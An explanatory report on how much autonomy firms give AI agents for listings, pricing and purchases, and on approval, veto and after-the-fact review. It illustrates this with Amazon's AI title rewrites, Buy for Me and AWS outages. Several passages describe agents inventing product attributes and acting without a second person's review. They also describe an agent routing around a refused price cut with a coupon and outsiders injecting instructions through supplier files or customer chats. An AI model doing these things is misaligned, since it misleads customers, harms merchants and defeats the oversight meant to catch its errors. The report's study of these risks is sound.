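# Which business decisions AI agents can take autonomously and which need human approval

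## What an AI agent decides and what approval means

An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) connected to tools that let it carry out a task in several steps and change things such as a price or a product listing. Companies now use agents to write listings, set prices, order stock, answer customers and publish text. Each of these jobs involves decisions that an employee used to make, and the company has to decide how much of that decision-making to give the agent. A person can approve each action before it happens, have the right to veto it, or review it only afterwards.

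There is no agreed definition of an AI agent, and the definition a survey uses affects how many agents it finds. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, counts any AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code or sending messages. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), an annual survey by the consultancy McKinsey, is stricter and counts only systems that plan and execute multiple steps of a workflow on their own.

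### From a supplier's spreadsheet to a live listing

For example, a supplier might send an online kitchenware shop a spreadsheet of 200 new products. One row, for a kettle, has a product code, "1.7L", "2200W", "s/s", a cost of $14.20, and a blank colour field.

An employee could paste that row into a chatbot and get back a description, but would still have to open the shop's system, choose a category, type in a price and press publish. A fixed rule acts without anyone's help, but handles only the cases its author foresaw. "Price equals twice the cost" turns $14.20 into $28.40 every time. But a rule that expects the words "stainless steel" either stalls on "s/s" or copies it unchanged onto the product page.

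An agent starts with an instruction and a set of tools for tasks such as reading files, searching the catalogue, editing a listing, setting a price and publishing. The model calls a tool, the surrounding software runs the call and returns the result, and the model uses that result to choose its next call. To list a kettle, for example, the agent opens the product spreadsheet, interprets "s/s" as stainless steel and fills in the capacity and power. It searches the manufacturer's site for the colour, which is missing from the spreadsheet. It then writes two paragraphs of description, compares similar kettles in the catalogue, proposes $29.99 and calls the publishing tool. The agent can look for the missing colour without a rule written for that case. This flexibility is the reason to use an agent, but it also causes some of its errors. If the search finds nothing, the model may make up a plausible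 colour, such as "brushed silver", which customers will read as fact.

Much of what makes this process dependable lies outside the model. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes stored memory, reusable written procedures, and standard formats for calling tools, all connected by a "harness", the software that runs the agent and constrains it. The paper treats approval gates as part of the harness. If the harness withholds the publishing tool until an employee clicks yes, the model cannot publish the kettle, whatever text it produces. An instruction asking the model to wait for approval is weaker, since it works only when the model follows it. For the same reason, *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) recommends building limits into the tools themselves. A pricing tool could, for example, reject any price below cost before the change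 reaches the shop.

### Recommending, flagging, deciding and executing

"The AI handles our listings" can mean that the AI recommends, flags, decides or executes. Recommending is suggesting an option to someone else, such as a price of $29.99. Flagging is marking an item for a person to check, such as a kettle whose stated wattage is far above that of similar models. The flag alone doesn't change whether the kettle is on sale. Deciding is settling which option will take effect, and executing is making the change in the shop's system.

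An agent can carry out a decision without making it. For example, an employee may choose a price and have the agent enter it on forty product pages. More often, the agent makes a decision that is described as something else or credited to a person. Some software described as "flagging" a listing also hides it until somebody clears it, which takes the product off sale. If an employee accepts a recommendation without reading it, the decision is in substance the agent's, even if the log records the employee's name.

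Approval also covers only the choices the employee can see. Before a price of $29.99 reaches the employee's screen, the agent has already picked the category and the comparable products and decided what "s/s" means. Unless the screen shows those choices too, no one has approved them.

### Three arrangements for one listing change

Suppose the kettle has been on sale for a month, and the agent proposes to retitle it "Energy-saving 1.7-litre kettle" and cut the price from $29.99 to $26.99.

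Under approval before action, a change the agent proposes takes effect only after a person approves it. Customers see the old page until then, even if the responsible employee is away for a week. This delay is useful if the shop has no evidence for the new page's "energy-saving" claim, but it can hurt the shop if a competitor has just cut its price.

With a veto window, the proposal takes effect after a set time, say 48 hours, unless a person rejects it. An employee's absence therefore lets the proposal through instead of blocking it. The window protects against bad decisions only if somebody receives notice of the proposal and has time to read it before the window closes. That person may work outside the firm that runs the agent. For example, when a marketplace such as Amazon changes a seller's listing, the seller is the one with reason to object.

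With review after action, the agent acts at once, and people later check all or a sample of what it did. The new title goes live within seconds. If the shop samples one change in twenty, this one has a 5 percent chance of being checked, and a reviewer who catches it on Monday may find that the claim has been up all weekend. But changes don't wait in a queue for approval, so the price cut reaches customers while it still matters.

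The harm from catching a mistake late depends on whether the decision is reversible, meaning that the firm can undo its effects completely, soon and at small cost. The title field itself is reversible, but sales made while it was wrong may not be. Similarly, if the agent enters a price of $2.69 instead of $26.99, an employee can correct it in a moment, but the firm still has to honour, cancel or dispute the orders placed at $2.69.

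Safin and Balta treat an action's reversibility as separate from who authorises it. A payment is just as hard to recover when a manager has signed it. They distinguish changes that are easy to undo, such as drafts and editable fields, from those that are hard to undo, such as payments and final submissions. A firm can sometimes make a hard-to-undo action easy to undo by "write staging", which puts a draft layer between the agent and the official record. For the kettle, the agent would write to a draft page, and a separate step would make the draft public. Any of the three arrangements can then govern that step.

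Escalation means that an agent stops and passes a decision to a person or a higher authority. It does so only when its own assessment calls for it, for instance because two supplier files contradict each other. An approval step, which Safin and Balta call a checkpoint, instead stops the agent before it acts, at the same point every time, however good its work looks.

The same authors describe a public-sector organisation that replaced one with the other. Its agent sorted incoming emails, PDFs and receipts and forwarded each to the responsible unit. In one version of the design, an expert confirmed every item before it went out. As the classifier became more accurate, the designers sent only low-confidence items to an expert. This change depends on the agent's confidence score being low when the agent is wrong. The authors use the case to illustrate a design and leave empirical testing to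 future work.

Escalation also takes up someone's time. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models a procurement manager with several agents, each handling one purchase. An agent that lacks a specification can search earlier orders for it, ask the manager, or continue with work that does not depend on the answer. Because the manager answers one question at a time, a question from one agent can delay another. The paper proves that no policy that considers each task in isolation is optimal. A rule such as "ask when unsure" therefore misses the effect on other tasks, even if the agent judges its own uncertainty well.

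### Older scales of automation

Engineers faced the same choice long before language models. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied remotely operated underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and nobody could yet build a robot that could do the work alone. The practical course was to let a computer control the arm for short tasks, such as taking a nut off a bolt, while an operator watched and could take over. Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale, from manual control to full automation, became the standard way to describe such arrangements.

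The ten levels already distinguished a person's consent from a person's veto, and a later scale did the same. According to a summary by the American research organisation MITRE, Endsley and Kiris (1995) proposed five levels. At one level, the system acts only if the human agrees. At the next, the system decides and acts, and the human can only veto. These two levels are early forms of approval before action and the veto window.

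A single scale gives one number to a job that has several parts. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split the job into gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting, and argued that designers can set each part anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic. In the kettle example, the shop can let the agent read the spreadsheet and compare prices unaided, leave the choice of price to an employee, and then let the agent do the data entry.

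Parasuraman and colleagues also judged a design mainly by its effect on human performance, and only secondarily by how reliable the system is and how serious its consequences are. They did so because automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. An employee who used to write listings and now approves 200 of them has become a proofreader, and may be worse at proofreading than at writing.

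*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) applies this thinking to language-model agents. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and describes five roles for that user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Under this definition, developers choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability. They can make a very capable agent stop before every action, or let a weak one run unattended on a small, well-defined task. A veto window puts the user somewhere between approver and observer.

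Safin and Balta add a second setting, the agent's reach, which runs from drafting text to making payments. They argue that the more an agent does alone, the less it should be able to touch, because a person has fewer chances to correct it. In one of their examples, an agent that scans new legislation and posts briefings to an internal dashboard can run without supervision because it alters no official record. An agent that files contracts from start to finish with no sign-off is, in their view, the hardest kind to deploy. By the same reasoning, a shop might let an agent monitor competitors' prices unsupervised but require approval before it changes any of the shop's own.

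### How many firms use agents

Tinkoff and colleagues report that 40 percent of organisations with annual revenue of $1 billion or more are scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27 percent a year earlier. This is the most quoted adoption figure, and Wang and colleagues cite it for organisations in general. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed flat at 22 percent, and 41 percent did not use agents at all. Most online shops belong in this smaller group.

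McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people between May 4 and June 8, 2026, and its figures are respondents' accounts of their own employers. No more than 12 percent of respondents reported scaled agents in any single function, with the highest shares in IT, knowledge management and software engineering. In consumer goods and retail, respondents most often named marketing and sales, which covers much of the work on listings and promotions.

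Anthropic analyzed 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by a model) from its business customers to see what agents do. Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls, while e-commerce, sales, finance and customer service each made up a few percent at most. Some form of human involvement appeared in 73 percent of the calls. Only 0.8 percent looked irreversible, such as an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 calls. The figures are rough because Claude did the classifying and Anthropic could not see what customers' systems did with the results. They also provide little evidence about shops, since the largest share of calls came from programming, where undoing a change is routine.

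### Three views on where to draw the line

Some people think a person should approve every consequential action. According to Safin and Balta's summary, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) argue that risks to people rise steadily with autonomy and that semi-autonomous systems offer the better balance of risk and benefit. Others would require approval only for decisions where a mistake would be serious and let the agent make the rest. The most permissive view is that agents should act first and people should check afterwards. Anthropic leans towards this view, describing effective oversight as "being in a position to intervene when it matters" and saying that this does not require approving every action.

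Much of the disagreement is about facts. Universal approval is worth the delays only if approvers catch the errors, even late in the day and near the end of a long queue. Selective approval requires a way to identify risky cases in advance, and if the agent does this, it has to recognize when to ask. The case for acting first and checking later depends on how agents have performed when firms let them run shops and set prices. Even if agents are accurate, there are also legal questions about who is responsible for a false claim or bad contract that an agent produced, and which decisions the law requires a person to make.

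## How agents write, change and publish product listings

To turn supplier data into a live product page, a shop has to extract the product's attributes, assign the product to a category, write a title and description, check the result against the shop's rules, and publish the page or hold it back. Language models can now do each step. Their errors differ from step to step, and many are visible only to someone who knows the product.

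### Typical errors at each step

Extraction means filling in structured fields, such as material, size and capacity, from whatever the supplier sent. Large retailers have too many fields for employees to check by hand. *Wayfair Uses AI to Catch and Correct Bad Product Listings* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the furniture retailer uses roughly 47,000 attributes to describe about 30 million items, and that its AI system corrects product details automatically. The usual error at this step is an invented value, such as the kettle's "brushed silver". An invented material can do more damage than an invented colour, because customers can compare the colour with the photo but can't see from a photo that a "solid oak" table is veneer.

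A product's category determines which searches and filters lead to it. Leah McHugh, a consultant on Amazon listings, described in Modern Retail's *Amazon Briefing* (2024) how Amazon's AI put more than 2 million of a seller's made-to-order printed products in the wrong categories. Sales immediately fell by about 60 percent because customers couldn't find the products, and the error took several weeks to fix. Marketplaces also group the sizes and colours of one product on a single page, and sellers complain that Amazon has grouped products that are not versions of each other.

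When a model writes or shortens a product title, it can change a fact without anyone noticing. *Amazon Title Requirements* (Sutton, 2026), written for Helium 10, which sells competing listing software, compares Amazon's AI rewrites with sellers' original titles. The rewrites kept close to 100 percent of the individual keywords, and Sutton judged them better than expected. But in the example Sutton prints, the original title gives a shelf's size as "14x7in" and the rewrite gives it as "15x8in". Sutton notes that the size is included and criticises only a broken search phrase. Unless the post misprints the rewrite, a specialist who was comparing the two titles for faults missed a wrong measurement.

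Models also add claims. In *Engage With Amazon*, a question-and-answer thread for sellers, Dougal_Amazon gives a sample rewrite for an insulated water bottle. The old title covers the material and how long drinks stay hot or cold. The new text adds that the bottle is "Ideal for gym, office, and outdoor adventures." That addition is unlikely to hurt anyone, but a model that pads the kettle's description in the same way might write "energy-saving" or "safe for children", and the seller would need evidence for those claims.

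Software can easily check rules about the form of a listing's text, such as character limits, banned words and required fields. Checking whether the text is true is harder. Amazon's scientists use language models for some of this work, and Amazon Science's *Using LLMs to improve Amazon product listings* reports that the method reaches parts of the catalogue that were previously too expensive to check. ZenML's *LLM powered product catalogue quality control at scale*, a summary of the same work, reports millions of listing updates a day and thousands of hours of human review saved. A model can detect a contradiction between a title and a size field, but if both give the same wrong size, it needs an outside record to detect the error.

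Automated checks produce false alarms and also miss bad listings. McHugh often handled cases in which Amazon's AI had flagged bullet points that broke no rule. *Study accuses Amazon, Walmart of deceiving shoppers with false 'Made in USA'* (Weaver, 2026) describes a study in which AI shopping assistants could often tell when a "Made in USA" label was false. According to the study, Amazon and Walmart were not using that technology to crack down on such listings. Detecting a bad listing helps customers only if the result is used in deciding whether to publish it.

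### How many listings a person sees

The last step is to sort listings into those that go live and those that wait for a person. Mirakl, which sells catalogue software to retailers and marketplaces, reports that its software passes 60 to 75 percent of products at the first check (Trifilio, 2026, *Catalog management is broken*). Suppliers correct another 20 to 34 percent after automatic feedback, and the retailer's staff review as little as 2 percent.

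These figures come from a vendor's own customers in 2025, and the 2 percent is the lowest result for any industry, not an average. A retailer at the low end of both ranges would still have staff review 20 percent of its products. In a catalogue of 500,000 products, that is 100,000 reviews, compared with 10,000 at 2 percent. The check also tests only whether a listing meets the retailer's data requirements, so a kettle listing with an invented colour can pass. The feedback to suppliers may be the more useful part of the design, because they can look at the product itself.

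eBay credits Magical Listing, its AI tool for creating listings, with a 50 percent increase in listings, but sellers complain of errors, disrupted workflows and no clear way to opt out (Morton, 2026, *eBay Calls AI Magical Listing A Success Amid Growing Seller Complaints*). Amazon says its listing tools generated more than 12 million listings in 2025, and that sellers accepted over 90 percent of the AI's recommendations (PPC Land, *Amazon forces 14 day review window on AI rewritten product titles*).

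A seller's acceptance of a listing is weak evidence that it is accurate, because the seller may click "accept" without reading it. To measure accuracy, a retailer would have to compare a random sample of published listings with the products, and none of the figures above comes from such a test.

### Amazon's 14-day veto window

Amazon gives sellers time to veto AI changes to their existing listings. In 2024, it announced that it would use AI to replace bullet points that broke its rules, and promised to show sellers any AI-generated quality improvements before publishing them. It tightened its title rules in January 2025. *New product title requirements effective January 21, 2025* gave brand owners 14 days to act on a suggested title before Amazon changed the title. A dashboard called Review Listing Changes later replaced the spreadsheet that brand owners had used to act on these suggestions.

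Amazon's AI currently uses the marketplace's catalogue and the brand's website to propose corrections and fill in missing attributes. The proposal appears in the dashboard with a publication date, and the brand owner can agree or disagree. Amazon tries to resolve disagreements automatically and, if that fails, tells the brand owner to open a support case. If nobody responds within 14 days, Amazon publishes the change. Brand owners can ask for a correction afterwards, but they can't opt out of receiving proposals.

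Michelle_Amazon writes in *Review Listing Changes Tool* that Amazon permanently excludes prices, ordering attributes and "legally sensitive attributes" from automated changes. Excluding these fields is sensible, but a sensitive claim can also appear in an ordinary field. For example, the title of Amazon's own sample water bottle includes "BPA-Free", a claim about a chemical. The dashboard leaves out updates to images and to "browse nodes", Amazon's term for its categories, so a brand owner who reviews every proposal could still miss a wrong photo or a move to the wrong category.

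A brand owner may not see a proposal in time. Sellers who replied to the guide and to the dashboard's launch notice asked for email alerts so that they wouldn't have to check the dashboard every day. A few weeks before the July 2026 title change, one seller reported that Amazon's link to the dashboard led to a different page. A brand owner may also receive too many proposals to check. If Amazon proposed 2,000 new titles for one brand on the same day, an employee would have to check 200 a day to finish within the window of ten working days.

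Under the terms in Michelle_Amazon's guide, anyone who uses the proposed content agrees that they have reviewed it and that it is accurate and lawful. The seller is therefore still responsible for the accuracy of a title, even if Amazon's software wrote it and Amazon published it because nobody objected.

### The July 2026 title rewrites

Amazon's *Updates to improve your product titles begin on July 27* (2026) announced the largest use of the review window so far. The notice, updated on June 10, limited titles to 75 characters, including spaces, in every category except media, and added an Item Highlights field for another 125 characters. After July 27, Amazon would gradually replace any title still over the limit with its AI's recommendation. Brand owners would have 14 days to review, modify and approve each recommendation.

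Amazon later moved the start to August 3 and said the changes would continue throughout 2026, according to EcommerceBytes' *Amazon's New Product Title Policy Also Applies to Its Own Listings*. Amazon promised to leave compliant titles alone and said sellers had updated more than 984 million titles since June. That figure doesn't measure how many titles contain mistakes.

When a brand owner rejects an ordinary proposal, the old text stays. But a title over 75 characters breaks the new rule and can't stay for good, so the brand owner can choose different wording but can't refuse the shortening. ZonGuru's *Amazon AI rewrote my title* warns sellers not to spend days on a support case asking for the old title back.

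Sellers who wanted control were better off shortening their titles before Amazon's software did. In *Amazon’s 75-Character Title Limit*, Kessler (2026), writing for an agency that manages Amazon listings, recommends that brands rewrite by hand the titles of their top 20 percent of products by sales. This puts human attention where a bad title would lose the most revenue. It doesn't protect against a dangerous error in the rewritten title of a slow-selling product, so a firm might also rewrite by hand the titles of products with safety or compatibility claims.

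### Sellers without a registered brand

Only brand owners in Amazon's Brand Registry, its programme for verified brands, get the 14-day review window. Kessler states that other sellers have no review window and that Amazon applies changes to their listings directly. This is consistent with Amazon's own instructions, in which Dougal_Amazon tells brand owners to review recommendations before they go live, and tells all sellers that they can view AI-applied changes in a change history and edit their listings at any time.

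The same rewrite by the same software therefore gets a veto window for one seller and only review after action for another. The difference depends on the sellers' brand status, which has little to do with how likely the rewrite is to be wrong or how much harm it could do. A small reseller of replacement parts may know better than the manufacturer's marketing department which machines a part fits, but will only find an error in the new title by checking it after publication. One seller on Amazon's forum asked who has authority over a title when several resellers offer the same product. In another thread, *Amazon AI is changing my titles*, a seller who had spent nearly a year regaining control of a catalogue wished "good luck" to anyone who is not the registered brand owner.

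### What sellers say went wrong

Sellers report several kinds of damage from Amazon's AI changing their product titles. In *Amazon's AI Changing the Title and Led to Return Spikes*, a seller writes that returns rose sharply after Amazon replaced a title with one that listed incorrect features. *Amazon AI is Ruining Product Titles* describes a seller's chance discovery that a title had lost crucial information and now ended in a stray hyphen. In *How to turn off the AI auto-change title function*, a seller on Amazon's European forum says that the AI added other companies' brand names to a title, and that Amazon then took the product down for misusing trademarks.

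In the replies to Amazon's *Use new dashboard to view changes to your brand’s product detail pages*, one seller reports changes that never appeared in the dashboard. Another says Amazon removed a brand name from product titles as part of a "customer satisfaction" test, also without showing the change for review. If these accounts are right, the veto window covers fewer of Amazon's changes than brand owners might assume.

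Forum posts can't show how often this happens, because sellers whose new titles are correct have little reason to post. Some sellers were at least partly satisfied. One found the first few title suggestions in 2026 "not bad" and applied them, but then ran into error messages. In 2024, Amazon told Modern Retail that the vast majority of sellers choose to use its AI suggestions and find them largely accurate, and that support staff are available around the clock to help with the rare mistakes.

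The complaints are better evidence of how hard a change can be to undo. The seller with the stray hyphen waited almost a month for Amazon's escalation team to restore the original title, and received several confirmations of a fix that had not happened. In practice, that change was not reversible, although in principle a seller can retype a title in a minute. The seller whose returns rose lost money before anyone could correct the page.

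### Buy for Me

Merchants had even less control when Amazon listed products from shops that had never agreed to sell there. Its Shop Direct programme shows products from other websites in Amazon's search results and sends the shopper to the merchant's site. For some products, a feature called Buy for Me lets the shopper stay on Amazon while an AI agent buys the product.

Amazon takes the descriptions, images and prices from the merchant's website, refreshes them regularly and may modify them for display. A shopper taps "Buy for Me" and confirms the address, shipping fees and payment method on an Amazon checkout page. Amazon's agent then places the order on the merchant's website with the shopper's payment details. The merchant receives what looks like an ordinary order from an unfamiliar email address, and is responsible for delivery, returns and customer service.

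Amazon launched the feature in April 2025 with about 65,000 items. An Amazon spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had more than 500,000 by early January 2026 (*Amazon AI tool blindsides merchants by offering products without their knowledge*, Bloomberg report in The Star). Many merchants learned of it only when strange orders arrived over Christmas, or when Angie Chua, founder of the stationery brand Bobo Design Studio, posted a video about it on December 28.

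Some of the listings were wrong. Sarah Burzio, who runs Hitchcock Paper Co in Virginia, sells a small stress ball. Amazon's page presented it as softball-sized, and a customer who ordered it was unhappy to receive the small one. Burzio had to explain to customers demanding refunds that her shop had filled the orders as they came in. Modern Retail reported in *Brands are upset that ‘Buy For Me’ is featuring their products* (2026) that Chua received orders for products that were out of stock or that she no longer sold, and that one of her vinyl stickers appeared with a photo of trousers. Amazon says that it doesn't generate AI images of brands' products, and it is unclear where the photo came from.

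Other listings could do harm even when they matched the merchant's website. Sammy Gorin, an artist in New York, keeps her wholesale prices behind a password and requires buyers there to prove that they are exempt from sales tax. She was able to buy one of her own wholesale products through Buy for Me. If ordinary shoppers could do the same, they would pay the wholesale price, and she might owe the tax. Mochi Kids, a children's clothing shop in Utah, found its catalogue of 4,000 products on Amazon, including goods from an independent brand that forbids its retailers to sell there. The shop had to assure the brand that it hadn't listed them. Checking the listings against the products would not have caught this problem, because the merchant hadn't given permission for them.

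Merchants could leave by emailing Amazon. Leaving took Karla Hackman, a jewellery artist in Santa Fe, from Saturday to Tuesday. Chua found that incomplete listings with jumbled titles remained after Amazon told her it had removed her products. When Burzio called Amazon's support line, a representative asked for her seller account number, which she didn't have, and suggested that she open an account for $39 a month.

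Amazon replied that it was testing both programmes, that they helped businesses reach new customers, and that it had received positive feedback. It said businesses could opt out at any time and would be removed promptly. The spokesperson did not explain why Amazon had enrolled merchants without telling them. It is uncertain how many merchants objected. By the time of the Bloomberg report, 187 other merchants had answered Chua's survey, but she had recruited them through her own campaign. Some merchants may have been glad of the extra sales, and Burzio was not worried until the complaints began.

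Buy for Me required shoppers to confirm an order before the agent bought anything. This kept the agent from buying something they hadn't chosen, but it didn't protect them against a wrong description. The shopper had only Amazon's page to go on and couldn't have known that the stress ball was smaller than it appeared. Burzio would have known immediately, but nobody showed her the listing. She learned of the mistake from the refund requests, which she had to handle.

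In March 2026, Amazon began letting merchants supply their own data through product feeds, which keep their catalogue, prices and stock levels up to date in Shop Direct. Live feeds should prevent many orders for sold-out products. By then, Shop Direct covered more than 100 million products from over 400,000 merchants, with tens of millions available through Buy for Me. Merchants who didn't want to take part still had to opt out.

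## The case for a person approving every consequential action

The case for human approval is that somebody usually knows enough to stop mistakes like the one in Amazon's listing for Sarah Burzio's stress ball, and asking that person before the agent acts is easier than correcting the mistake afterward. A firm that takes this view would let an agent research and draft freely, but would require a person's approval before it changes anything that matters to a customer, a supplier or the firm's accounts.

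### How an agent's mistakes differ from an employee's

One reason to treat agents more strictly than employees is that an agent's errors are fast and tend to repeat. A tired employee might misread "s/s" on one row of a supplier's spreadsheet and get it right on the next. An agent that takes "s/s" to mean "silver" will probably do so on every row that contains it, and can publish all the errors within minutes. Adding a second agent doesn't help much if it uses the same model and instructions. Amazon's AI made this kind of mass error when it miscategorised one seller's printed products.

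If a person must approve actions before the agent takes them, such a fault stays in the queue of proposals. If all 200 new listings contain the same error, the employee will see it in the first one and can reject the whole batch. An error in only a few listings is harder to find. If four of the 200 contain "s/s", an employee who approves the batch after reading ten random listings has about an 81 percent chance of seeing none of the four, so someone has to look at all 200 to find them reliably.

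Outsiders can also manipulate an agent. A language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, and can confuse the two. A supplier's file could contain an instruction to price a kettle at $1, or a customer could claim that a manager had already promised a refund. Customers have persuaded agents running shops to give discounts. An approver who took no part in the conversation is harder to persuade, and would probably question the $1 price. But an attacker who knows about the approver can try to hide the harmful change behind a summary that looks routine.

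A firm can switch off an agent, but it can't fine it or dock its pay. An employee whose name goes on the approval also has a personal reason to check the action. If a false claim later appears on a product page, the firm can find out who approved it, when, and what the screen showed at the time. Holding that employee responsible is fair only if they had the time and authority to refuse.

### The argument against fully autonomous agents

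*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) makes a related argument about AI agents in general. Its four authors work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They rank agents on five levels. At the first, the model produces text that has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, it chooses between paths in the program. At the third, it picks tools and their inputs, and at the fourth, it decides which step comes next and when to stop. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code. The kettle agent is at the fourth level, because developers decide which tools exist and the model decides which to use, when and how.

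Their argument has roughly five premises:

1. Each level gives the system some control that a user or developer had before. This is close to true by definition, and applies to shops as much as to anything else.
2. Language models make false statements that look correct, and may treat similar cases differently. The kettle's invented colour is an error of this kind.
3. Autonomy magnifies these faults, because the agent builds each step on the last. An agent that puts the kettle in the wrong category may compare it with the wrong products and so set the wrong price.
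4. An agent connected to more systems can do more damage, either by mistake or because an attacker has hijacked it. The authors' example is commercial: an agent with access to a bank account for making purchases could also drain the account.
5. An agent that writes and runs its own code without fixed limits could override human control. The worst harms here include loss of life, for example with autonomous surgeons or missile systems. Few business decisions carry that risk, and an agent that can only call a shop's own tools doesn't have this freedom.

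The authors find these risks but "no clear benefit" in full autonomy, and conclude that developers should not build fully autonomous agents. They prefer semi-autonomous systems, which leave people some control.

The paper's premises about errors and access apply directly to business decisions, but its conclusion mostly does not, because a shop agent with a fixed set of tools is already semi-autonomous. To support approval of every consequential action, the paper would also have to show that approval controls the risk better than, say, a spending limit or an easy way to undo changes, which it doesn't try to do.

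Mitchell and colleagues reviewed research, product descriptions, industry surveys and news articles, and judged how autonomy affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and security. They didn't measure how often agents at each level of autonomy fail. They write that "the more control a user cedes, the more risks arise from the system", but also find that autonomy can make agents more efficient and helpful. A firm would have to weigh those gains against the risks, but the paper gives no figures for either.

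A false alarm in 1980 can help in deciding how approval should work. Computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America, and bomber crews rushed to their stations. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. An employee who sees only an agent's own summary can't make that kind of comparison before approving an action.

### Confirmation steps in agent platforms

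Companies that sell tools for building agents already offer approval steps. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, has two. "User confirmation" pauses the agent before it runs a chosen function, shows the user the function's name and values, and lets the user answer yes or no. "Return of control" sends the proposed call to the customer's own software, which can show it to a person, check it, change the values or reject it.

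For the kettle's price cut, user confirmation would let an employee decide whether to run the pricing function with the value 26.99. Return of control would also let the employee change the price to $27.99 before the function runs.

LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets a reviewer approve, edit or reject individual tool calls. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks.

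A firm that wants approval from a responsible person has to send the request to that person, and a built-in confirmation step may not do so. AWS describes its two methods as ways for end users to approve actions, and demonstrates them with an agent that helps employees request time off. An employee who confirms the dates has checked that the agent understood the request, but a manager has to decide whether the company can spare that employee on those days. Buy for Me had the same gap, since the shopper confirmed each order but the merchant never approved the listing.

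### What Amazon changed after its outages

According to news reports in early 2026, Amazon tightened its requirements for human sign-off after its AI tools caused outages. The reports cover two separate episodes, and Amazon has confirmed a new review rule in only one of them.

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, a service that helps customers track their cloud spending, failed in one region. According to the Financial Times, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes without oversight. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the report, which said that the outage lasted 13 hours and that the AI tools had an operator's permissions and could make changes without a second person's review. Amazon blames misconfigured access controls, which it says could happen with any developer tool, and says that no customers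 contacted it about the interruption. But it did add "mandatory peer review for production access", meaning access to the live systems that customers use. As The Stack noted, Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether it meant access for agents.

The second episode involved Amazon's shop. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes four high-severity incidents in one week in March 2026, one of which kept shoppers from checkout, prices and account information for six hours. The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) includes both that report and Amazon's denial. In its own statement, Amazon says reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools are false. It also says that only one of the incidents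 involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code.

Amazon seems to have tightened review of its most important systems. NDTV's *Amazon announces a 90-day code safety reset across critical engineering systems*, citing Business Insider, quotes an internal document announcing "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of Amazon's store. The temporary policy covered about 335 systems and, according to Particle.news' *Amazon Imposes 90-Day Code Safety Reset After Retail Outages*, required two people to review code changes to them, whether or not AI had helped write the changes.

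These reports are compatible with Amazon's denial, because a rule for everyone who changes a critical system doesn't single out engineers who use AI. But the senior sign-off requirement remains a disputed newspaper report. The peer review Amazon introduced after the December failure is the better example of a company tightening approval, although Amazon doesn't accept that AI caused the failure.

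The only March incident that Amazon connects with AI counts against universal approval. Amazon says that an engineer followed inaccurate advice, which an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Having a person between the AI and the live system did not prevent the mistake. Amazon also says that its systems allowed the error to have a broader impact than it should have, which suggests limiting the damage any one change can do, whoever approves it.

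### What an approver has to see

The engineer might have caught the mistake if the tool had named the wiki page and the date of its last update. Similarly, an employee who gets the message "Update kettle pricing?" with yes and no buttons can't tell what clicking yes would do.

A better request would give the exact change, from $29.99 to $26.99, using the values the software will send rather than the agent's paraphrase. It would show that the new price will appear on the shop's own site and two marketplaces, and that the margin on each kettle will fall from $15.79 to $12.79 before fees. It would also link to the competing kettles the agent compared, with the time it read each price. An employee would then have good reason to reject the change if one of the links led to a one-litre travel kettle.

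AWS's user confirmation supplies the function's name and values, so it covers the exact change. The developer has to add the old price, the effect on the margin and the sources. The software also has to run the call with the values the employee approved, because the approval doesn't cover a price the agent changes afterward.

The request should also explain what happens after a refusal. AWS's *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function* states that the function doesn't run if the user denies it. But the agent may still be trying to match a competitor's price, so it might propose $27.49 a minute later or create a 10 percent coupon, which has almost the same effect. To stop the price cut, the refusal has to apply to every tool that could produce it. A late refusal can also leave work half done, for example if the agent has already emailed customers about the offer. Some approval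 screens don't allow a real refusal, as with Amazon's shortened titles.

### Which actions count as consequential

An agent makes many tool calls to list one kettle, and there is little point in approving each search of the catalogue. How much work approvers have therefore depends on what "consequential" means. If it means irreversible, they will have little to do, since very few of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample were irreversible. If it means anything customers can see, it covers most of what a listing agent is for. At three minutes each, approving 200 new listings would take an employee ten hours.

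Official guidance leaves much of this choice to the firm. In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand published joint guidance on agents. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) summarises it as calling for mandatory human approval of high-risk actions, which is narrower than requiring approval for every consequential action. Singapore's framework for agents suggests approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything else the user specifies. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes that firms classify actions in advance by whether their effects can be reversed, and require explicit authorisation for the irreversible ones.

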